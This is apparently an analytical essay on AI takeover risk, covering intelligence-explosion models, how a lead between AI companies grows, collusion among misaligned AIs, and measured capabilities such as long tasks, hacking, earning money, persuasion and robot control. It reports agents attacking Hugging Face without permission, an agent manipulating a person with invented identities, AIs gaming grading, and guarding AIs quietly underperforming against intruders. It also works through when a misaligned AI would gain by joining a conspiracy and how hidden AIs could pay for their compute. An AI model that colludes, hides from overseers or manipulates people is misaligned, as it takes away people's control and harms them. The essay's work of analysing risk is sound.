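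Nobody knows *r* precisely. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the usual estimate, which divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But some inventions help mainly in very large training runs, and companies have been making their runs larger, so those inventions look better than they would on a fixed stock of machines.

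Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient, but they might be only 2.5 times as efficient in a training run of the 2025 size. Davidson thinks the distortion is probably small and asks companies to publish the data that would settle it. But with these numbers the growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9. So even a modest correction could change whether the model predicts an explosion.

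It is also uncertain whether researchers' cleverness produced the past gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. AIs might be very good at filtering and writing training data, but it is less obvious that these gains would continue if the stock of machines stayed fixed.

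### Forethought's estimate and Thorstad's objections

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts fast progress by extending current trends. The cost of running an AI at a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the amount of research AIs can do would grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AIs matched all human researchers in one year, the combined research effort of humans and AIs would be about 13 times as large a year later. The paper concludes that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

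The paper predicts that these trends will eventually end. It estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other inputs, and that better algorithms might add a factor of 1,000 over the same period. Together, that would be a ten-million-fold increase, or about fivefold a year for a decade. The paper also predicts slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. But every company with enough chips would benefit from these trends, so although they are a reason to expect fast progress, they are not in themselves a reason to expect a single winner.

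The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth on this scale would continue for long. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Fast growth often flattens out. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026.

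One of Thorstad's main objections is that good ideas become harder to find as more are discovered. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

The chip example may support the other side. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. By the usual formula, that gives an *r* of about 5. People did the research, and better chips did not produce more people, so chips didn't improve explosively. Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion only if it falls faster than AI increases the amount of research.

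Thorstad answers that more computing power doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. This is a serious objection to a scenario in which machines become thousands of times more intelligent than people. It is weaker when gains are measured by chess rating, because every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning, which matter to an AI in a conflict.

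Bottlenecks are another problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research the slow part might be experiments, which need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One of its two models suggests that they can do so fairly well. The other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that they can't, in which case millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Data from four companies over eleven years isn't enough to choose between the models.

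A newer model makes bottlenecks look less decisive. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that advances in one field help research in others and that the extra income pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Real growth can't be infinite, but the model shows that diminishing returns in a single field needn't stop the whole process.

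Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He disputes the claim that AI will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument therefore does little to rule out AI reaching a threshold near the human level, and counts mainly against one system getting far ahead of all the others.

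### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't show whether the work got faster, since an AI might take over tasks that people would have finished just as quickly.

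For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

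The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the team found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this to mean that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away. But people define RSI in very different ways, as two researchers at METR (2026) complain, and a feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to cause runaway progress.

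Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thinks that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Suppose that each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the pace of research. After the first doubling, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and all the steps after the first doubling fit into a year. This depends on whether the doubling repeats, which we can't tell from a single observed doubling.

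The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that this acceleration is a new kind of event. A comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

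If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level, but if the gain compounds, the pace should soon double again. OpenAI's jump put it ahead for a while and then Anthropic caught up, so a burst of speed at one company has not so far left the others behind permanently.

OpenAI's chief scientist has published a different kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

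The steep fall may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If people did that research and its results merely arrived together, the line would bend this way with little help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it should be the default explanation unless a better one is found. If it is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements.

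Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a lot of progress, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and raised the same limitation. AI probably now speeds up the work of building AI, but none of this evidence shows that *r* is above 1.

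### How a lead grows or shrinks

The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. Cotra argued in June 2026 that such a gap could become enormous if AI greatly accelerates AI research. A company a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at research could soon have an AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

In the growth model, the leader's advantage grows if *r* is above 1. Suppose two companies have equal machines, one starts three months after the other, and the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and 4.9 times as efficient fifteen months later. If *r* is 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 1.5 times to 1.1 times over the same period. The leader stays three months ahead in both cases, but with *r* above 1 it gets more done in each successive month.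 The model assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

A large enough lead would give whoever controls the AI a decisive strategic advantage. Cotra worries that this could be the AI company itself. She argues that if the police and armed forces had to rely on the company's AI for protection, and the company had trained it to obey its chief executive, double agents would in effect be running the government. The company might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. One reader thought the government would more likely nationalise the AI companies first, or at least take a great deal of control over them.

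A misaligned AI would be in the same position, with the company's machines, reputation and access to governments, and no other AI would be good enough to catch it. Cotra's proposals are partly meant to prevent this sort of gap. She would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body to check both. Selling the best model would help defenders keep up, but it would also put a possibly misaligned AI into many more places. Cotra also accepts that a close race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe.

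### Why a lead may not be enough

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a single winner in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might start small and improve itself so quickly that it overtook the whole world. Hanson replied that progress mostly consists of many small innovations in many organisations, which trade and copy them and fail to keep them secret. Farming and industry both made economies grow far faster, yet no small group used either to take over the world.

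Britain's early lead in industry helped it rule about a quarter of the world, so a lead can matter a great deal without being decisive. The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture, with several companies using similar methods to build similar systems. But Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens once an AI improves its own design, and AIs have barely begun to do that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any particular level of AI would be decisive. (They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) They imagine AI capability as a series of levels. People who favour a race seem to assume that at some level an AI's owner could dominate everyone at lower levels, including those just one level behind. It is at least as plausible that an AI at level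 30 could dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, T rises as the rivals' AI gets better.

They also list several things that rivals could do to stay close:

- **Imitate the leader.** A company can train its own model on the answers that a competitor's model gives to customers. This is usually cheaper than making the original advance.
- **Steal the model.** On a five-level scale of security, where only the top level stops the best-equipped states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.
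- **Sabotage or bomb the data centres.** A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a strong reason to attack before that happens.

These options work much better for a powerful state than for anyone else, and only if the state notices it is falling behind. They may also need to work fast. If ability doubled every month, a stolen model would be one-eighth as capable as the leader's newest one after three months, unless the thief had enough chips and skill to keep improving it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that self-improving software could still create a large lead, particularly if returns don't diminish quickly.

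An attack is also a poor way for people to keep control. It might stop the leader, but it could start a war, and the Spanish conquests suggest that a divided, chaotic world is easier to take over. An AI might encourage each side to believe the other was about to win.

Suppose there is no theft or bombing, four companies have equal hardware, and the leader's AI is some multiple as capable as each of the others. If capabilities add up, a leader whose AI is 1.2 times as capable as each rival's has 29% of the total, and one whose AI is 8 times as capable has 73%. To outweigh its three rivals combined, the leader needs an AI more than 3 times as capable as each of theirs. A three-month lead provides that only if capability doubles in less than about two months. This is far faster than AI progresses in a typical year, but well within the range imagined by people who expect an intelligence explosion.

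Abilities won't simply add up. An attacker may need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything, and a slightly better AI may find a flaw that none of the others can. But defenders don't have to conquer anyone. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), argues that building the means to resist domination usually takes less time than building the means to dominate. It gives the example of the United States, which had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union but did not gain control of the world. However, the United States made little effort to use the bomb for that purpose, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems.

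A lot would also depend on where the rivals' AI is in use. Buterin's hope that defenders would have capable AI of their own assumes that hospitals, armies and software companies use it. A leader that keeps its best AI secret can prepare against rival systems it can buy and study, while its rivals would be defending themselves against an AI they had never seen.

### Would AIs side with one another?

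This section has so far assumed that the rivals' AIs side with their owners. The worst case for people is that the AIs join forces, as they do in *AI 2027*. A group of AIs could then cross the takeover threshold even if none of them had a large lead over the rest.

For that to happen, several AIs have to be misaligned at once. Suppose each of four leading systems has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four are misaligned is about 6%. If one common training fault determines whether all four are misaligned, the probability is 50%. If Cotra is right about how similar the training is, the second case is closer to the truth. Theft and imitation make the problem worse. A state that steals the leader's model to restore the balance of power also gets the model's faults, and the two sides then have copies of the same AI.

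AIs that share a fault can still have conflicting goals, as two AIs would if each wanted to control everything. To conspire, they would have to prefer a bargain with each other to whatever people could offer them. Suppose a joint takeover has a 30% chance of success and the AIs would split the world equally. An AI with one partner can expect 15% of the world on average, and an AI with three partners 7.5%. If people would reliably give an AI a tenth of the resources it wants for exposing the plot, the first AI should join and the second should not. The figures are arbitrary and assume that an AI cares only about its average share, but they illustrate why a conspiracy might become less attractive as it grows, as well as harder to hide.

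People would have to make a believable offer to get an AI to come forward, because an AI that expects its owners to retrain it as soon as it confesses has little reason to do so. AIs that plot together also have trouble trusting each other. In *AI 2027*, a shared successor solves this problem because once it serves both AIs, neither has to trust the other. Until then, each has to check that the other has not hidden something in the successor, while their owners are also looking.

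The size of the lead affects this bargain too. If one AI is eight times as capable as its partners, it may be able to discard them after the takeover. They should be able to foresee that, so a leader that far ahead has more trouble finding partners, though it also needs them less. Partners of nearly equal ability can enforce a deal more easily. AIs are therefore most likely to make a stable bargain when they are nearly equal, which is exactly when people were relying on them to balance one another.

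The rivals' AIs could help a takeover without making any bargain. An AI that guards a company's computers might do slightly worse work when the intruder is another AI, or decide not to report something odd. It would not have to communicate with the intruder or know its goals. The company could test for this by staging break-ins, but they would have to be realistic enough that the AI could not tell they were staged.

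## Which of the steps can present AI systems already take?

Takeover scenarios require an AI that can work for a long time without help, break into computers, earn money, persuade people and eventually control machines. Researchers have measured all five abilities, though mostly on tasks where nobody was trying to stop the AI.

### Long tasks

METR measures how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

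METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. One can write the curve as

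p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an AI with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of only 16 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. But 99% is roughly the reliability that a plan with fifty actions needs if a single failure would end it.

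An AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Trying again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed, so an AI with many chances could still get stuck on a single step like that.

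The human times are uncertain too. METR added longer tasks because its earlier ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the error would hardly affect a forecast.

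A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained, most can be scored by a computer, and the people who set the human times had no background in the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how agents do on the company's own research. The results vary widely, even within software at one company. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

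The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the forecasts that people draw from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, whereas extrapolating from METR's results would give about nine hours and six hours, respectively. The gap is probably smaller at 50% success, since the 46% success rate at OpenAI on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of around two hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would matter a lot at high success rates. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the others to score 80%.

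If real work lagged behind METR's tasks by a constant factor of 33, it would be about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. If the gap keeps widening, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the messy work a takeover involves, but a few months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether it will.

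AI does worst where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers might use, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models it rated a year earlier. The weakness matters because a takeover would involve many judgements that the AI could not check in advance, such as whom to trust and when to stop hiding.

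### Breaking in and earning money

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence of a practical gain in finding them. An attacker who can find new flaws may get into well-maintained systems, where known flaws are fixed quickly, and these are the systems that guard weapons and the best AI models. Epoch AI's review is six months old, though, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

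Attacks by people who use AI provide a different sort of evidence. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Because the attackers used ordinary tools against poorly defended targets, the report doesn't show what the strongest unreleased model could do against a careful opponent.

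AI systems have improved most sharply at earning money. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Reviewers judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

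The index supplies the projects, so an agent doesn't have to find clients, persuade them to hire it, or get paid without a legal identity. The hidden population of a million AIs would have to do all three, and if its nearly 70,000 chips each rent for $2 an hour, it would need about $3.4 million a day. Projects in the index averaged roughly $600, so an AI that succeeds at 41.3% of them and gets nothing for the rest earns about $250 per attempt. The AIs would have to take on more than 13,000 projects a day and would leave nearly 8,000 clients a day dissatisfied. A million AIs could probably do that much work, but they would have trouble doing it unnoticed, whereas a few dozen AIs could easily cover their costs.

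### Persuading people and controlling robots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments on persuasion. In it, 19 language models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training for persuasion and better instructions mattered more than model size or tailoring the arguments to the person. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

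An opinion about a political issue is much easier to change than an official's willingness to break the law, and the participants had no colleagues to object. The loss of accuracy would also hurt an AI that needed people to trust it for years, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. The models in the experiment are old, but newer ones may not be much more persuasive, because size mattered less than training.

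Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent, without authorisation, used invented identities to seek a real person's approval for harmful code. One incident can't establish how often such attempts succeed, but it shows that present agents will sometimes try to manipulate people.

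How good an AI has to be at recruiting people depends on whether it needs a particular person or can use anyone who agrees to help. Suppose an AI approaches 10,000 strangers, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of agreeing to help and a one-in-100 chance of reporting it. It can expect ten helpers and a hundred reports. Ten helpers may be enough to rent servers, if nobody connects the reports. If the AI needs one particular general, the same skill gives it a 0.1% chance of success.

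General-purpose language models can now control robots, at least in simulation. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave several of them a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a model not built mainly for robotics, but at that rate a robot would complete five such tasks in a row only about 8% of the time. A simulation also leaves out worn parts and whatever else its designers didn't think of. Of the five abilities, robot control is furthest from what a takeover without human help would need, because machines would have to run factories and repair one another.

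| Ability | Latest reading | Setting of the test | What a takeover would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Up to 27 hours at 50% success | Self-contained technical tasks | Messy work in which some errors are fatal |
| Hacking | About seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws | Public tests and reports | Particular, well-guarded targets |
| Earning money | 41.3% of projects | Freelance work handed to the AI | Finding clients and keeping the money |
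| Persuasion | Up to about 16 points out of 100 | Conversations about politics | Officials who would have to break the rules |
| Controlling robots | 61 of 100 episodes | Simulation | Factories that run without people |

We can't meaningfully average these results, because they're in different units, and we can't rely on the lowest one either. The weakest ability limits a route that needs all of them, but an AI that can get people to build and run the robots doesn't need to control any itself. None of the five tests measures whether an AI can stay hidden while people look for it, although nearly every scenario depends on that.

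### What could "half the way" measure?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating by AI systems known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full-blown takeover.

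The remark is mostly about how agents behave, rather than what they are able to do. In a later clarification, which Moody quotes, Cotra compared the incidents by the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their misaligned goals were, and how much they deceived. Another jump of the same size might lead agents to try hard to keep a "rogue deployment" going inside an AI company, meaning AIs running on the company's machines outside its control. Cotra separately forecast that agents would probably be *able* to do this within six months, by the end of February 2027. That forecast assumes very fast progress.

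So Cotra's "50%" doesn't mean that present AI is halfway between human level and the takeover threshold T. "Halfway" would be hard to define here anyway, because it depends on the scale and the starting point, and no fact about AI determines which to choose. Suppose a takeover required an AI with a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. A 27-hour horizon is a little over 1% of the way there if we count in hours, 43% if we count in doublings from one hour, where models stood in March 2025, and 63% if we count in doublings from one minute.

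Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

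Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem affects every measure of AI. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but Lewis says no scale of AI ability has units like that. A small gain on a test could reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none. We can usually tell from tests which of two models is better, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, nobody can say what fraction of the distance to T remains.

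Recent incidents closely resemble Sable's early moves, so someone could mean half the *steps* instead. But the number of steps left depends on how the storyteller divides them, and the share completed doesn't indicate how hard the next one is.

Cotra's remark is perhaps most useful as a report of surprise. She had thought about takeovers for years and had seen the evidence up close, and she found the agents' behaviour much worse than she expected. Her surprise is some evidence about what AIs will attempt, but weaker evidence about what they can do.

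### The warnings and the sceptics

Two weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under one controller. Amodei's range runs from March to September 2027, but Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported only the six-month figure.

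Part of this forecast is quite plausible. Someone who builds a botnet can pick the worst-defended machines, and the British report suggests that plenty of organisations neglect basic security. If only 1% of a billion computers were easy to capture, an attacker could still take ten million. Keeping them is harder, since owners can repair or disconnect them. "The entire internet" also includes large companies and governments with good defences, and no public measurement shows an AI that could defeat them all.

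Even if Amodei is right, the event he describes falls well short of a takeover. He estimates that it could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but even $500 billion is less than half a percent of annual world output, which is over $100 trillion. People would also still control most of the weapons that Steckler lists. The greater danger is that the botnet would give the agents computing power that nobody can easily switch off, which would remove one of the limits on how many AIs could run in hiding.

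Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, makes the strongest claim. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards AI for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that AIs are learning to game the grading. His forecast is about AI's goals as well as its abilities. "High" could mean 10% or 60%, and several generations of AI could appear within three years. If METR's trend continued for that long, the horizon would double ten times, from 27 hours to more than 27,000, or about 14 years of one person's work. Present measurements neither confirm nor refute Christiano's view, which depends on whether the trend continues and whether it applies outside software.

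The technology writer Glyn Moody calls talk of agents going "rogue" in these incidents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. This is a fair warning against reading a human rebellion into the agents' behaviour, though Moody admits that it is hard to find other words for some of what they did. The word hardly matters to the question of ability, because if agents can break into a company's computers, they can do so whether they are rebelling or just trying too hard to get a good score.

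The computer scientist Cal Newport raises a more substantial objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that it is many key innovations away if it is possible at all. He considers their belief that AI will soon improve itself an old futurist idea that lets them avoid the technical details. He blames the July attack on negligence, and likens OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway hoping that one doesn't crash. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

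Newport is right that careless experiments make incidents more likely, and that better precautions would prevent many of them. But negligence doesn't explain how the agents were able to use the opportunity it gave them. His claim about superintelligence also doesn't weaken the short-path argument. One of his readers pointed out that large numbers of fast agents could cause immense harm without superintelligence. Another doubted that the missing innovations were so far off, since models had gone from scoring about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it within months. A test score can't prove that no innovations are missing, but results like this make it harder to be confident that progress will stop short of T.

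### Does success in software carry over to the later steps?

AI companies have made the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works well for code and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the results may take years and people may disagree about them.

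Most of the later steps in a takeover belong to the second kind. A model can't practise winning over a real general a million times. Factory work gives clear results, because a machine either works or doesn't, but each attempt takes time and materials. Simulations help train robots, and AIs might practise politics on simulated people, though they could easily learn tricks that don't work on real ones.

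METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, which gives some reason to expect progress there too. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a field's horizon were 1,000 times shorter than software's but grew at the same pace, the field would be about three years behind (ten doublings of 3.6 months). If its horizon doubled only once a year, it would need ten years to reach software's current level. The pace therefore matters more than the lag, and researchers have measured the pace mainly in technical fields.

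Success in software is most informative about the first steps of the route Cotra describes. AI companies do most of their work on computers, and AI already does a growing share of their research. An AI that could hide in a company's systems and influence how it trains the next models might therefore gain great power before it needed robots or the help of a general. Present agents have some of the necessary skills, but their failures on OpenAI's complex coding tasks suggest that they would make mistakes, which staff looking for intruders could notice.

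After that, people might provide much of what the AI lacks, as they do in *AI 2027*. Higher scores on software tasks could lead businesses and armies to trust AI with decisions that no test covers. How far this goes depends partly on people, who could rely on AI for code but keep it away from weapons and from control over its own training.

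## Is there a ceiling on intelligence close to the human level?

If intelligence has a low enough natural limit, AI could keep improving for years and still never be able to take control of the world. People mean different things by such a limit. Some mean that nobody could build a machine that thinks much better than a person, which is a claim about the intelligence ceiling C. Others mean that no intelligence, however great, could do certain tasks much better than people already do. This is a claim about headroom, which varies by task. Still others mean that better thinking would not get much more done, because experiments, factories and other people would be just as slow. This is a claim about the returns to intelligence, and if it is right, it raises the takeover threshold T but doesn't change C.

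Evidence for one of these limits often isn't evidence for the others. For example, even if nobody can forecast next month's weather, a machine might still do algebra better than we do, and better algebra might still be useful.

### How much better than a brain could a machine be?

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) lists several biological limits on the human brain. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brain cells use a lot of energy and pass on signals slowly and not very reliably, and a bigger brain has to give more of its space to wiring. These limits are unrelated to whether more intelligence would be useful, so it would be a strange coincidence if thinking stopped improving at exactly the brain size that people can give birth to and feed. Most of these limits don't apply to machines. For example, a brain runs on about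 20 watts, while a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 2.5 million brains.

This makes a ceiling just above the human level unlikely, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Sotala accepts that each gain in intelligence may have brought less benefit than the one before for a long time, and that evolution kept favoring more intelligence because the added benefit still outweighed the drawbacks.

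More intelligence seems to keep helping at the top of the human range. Sotala cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Within the top 1%, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. Among people at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% did. At least for inventing things, differences in talent don't seem to matter less and less toward the top, though we might expect them to if human intelligence were like Chollet's nearly round ball. However, very talented children may also get better teachers, which could explain some of the gap.

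Speed is the easiest advantage to put a number on. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people:

1. A transistor can switch on and off about a billion times a second.
2. Suppose that doing the work of one neural spike, the pulse that a brain cell sends to others, takes 1,000 switches one after another. Transistors could then do the work of a million successive spikes each second.
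3. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second, and 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

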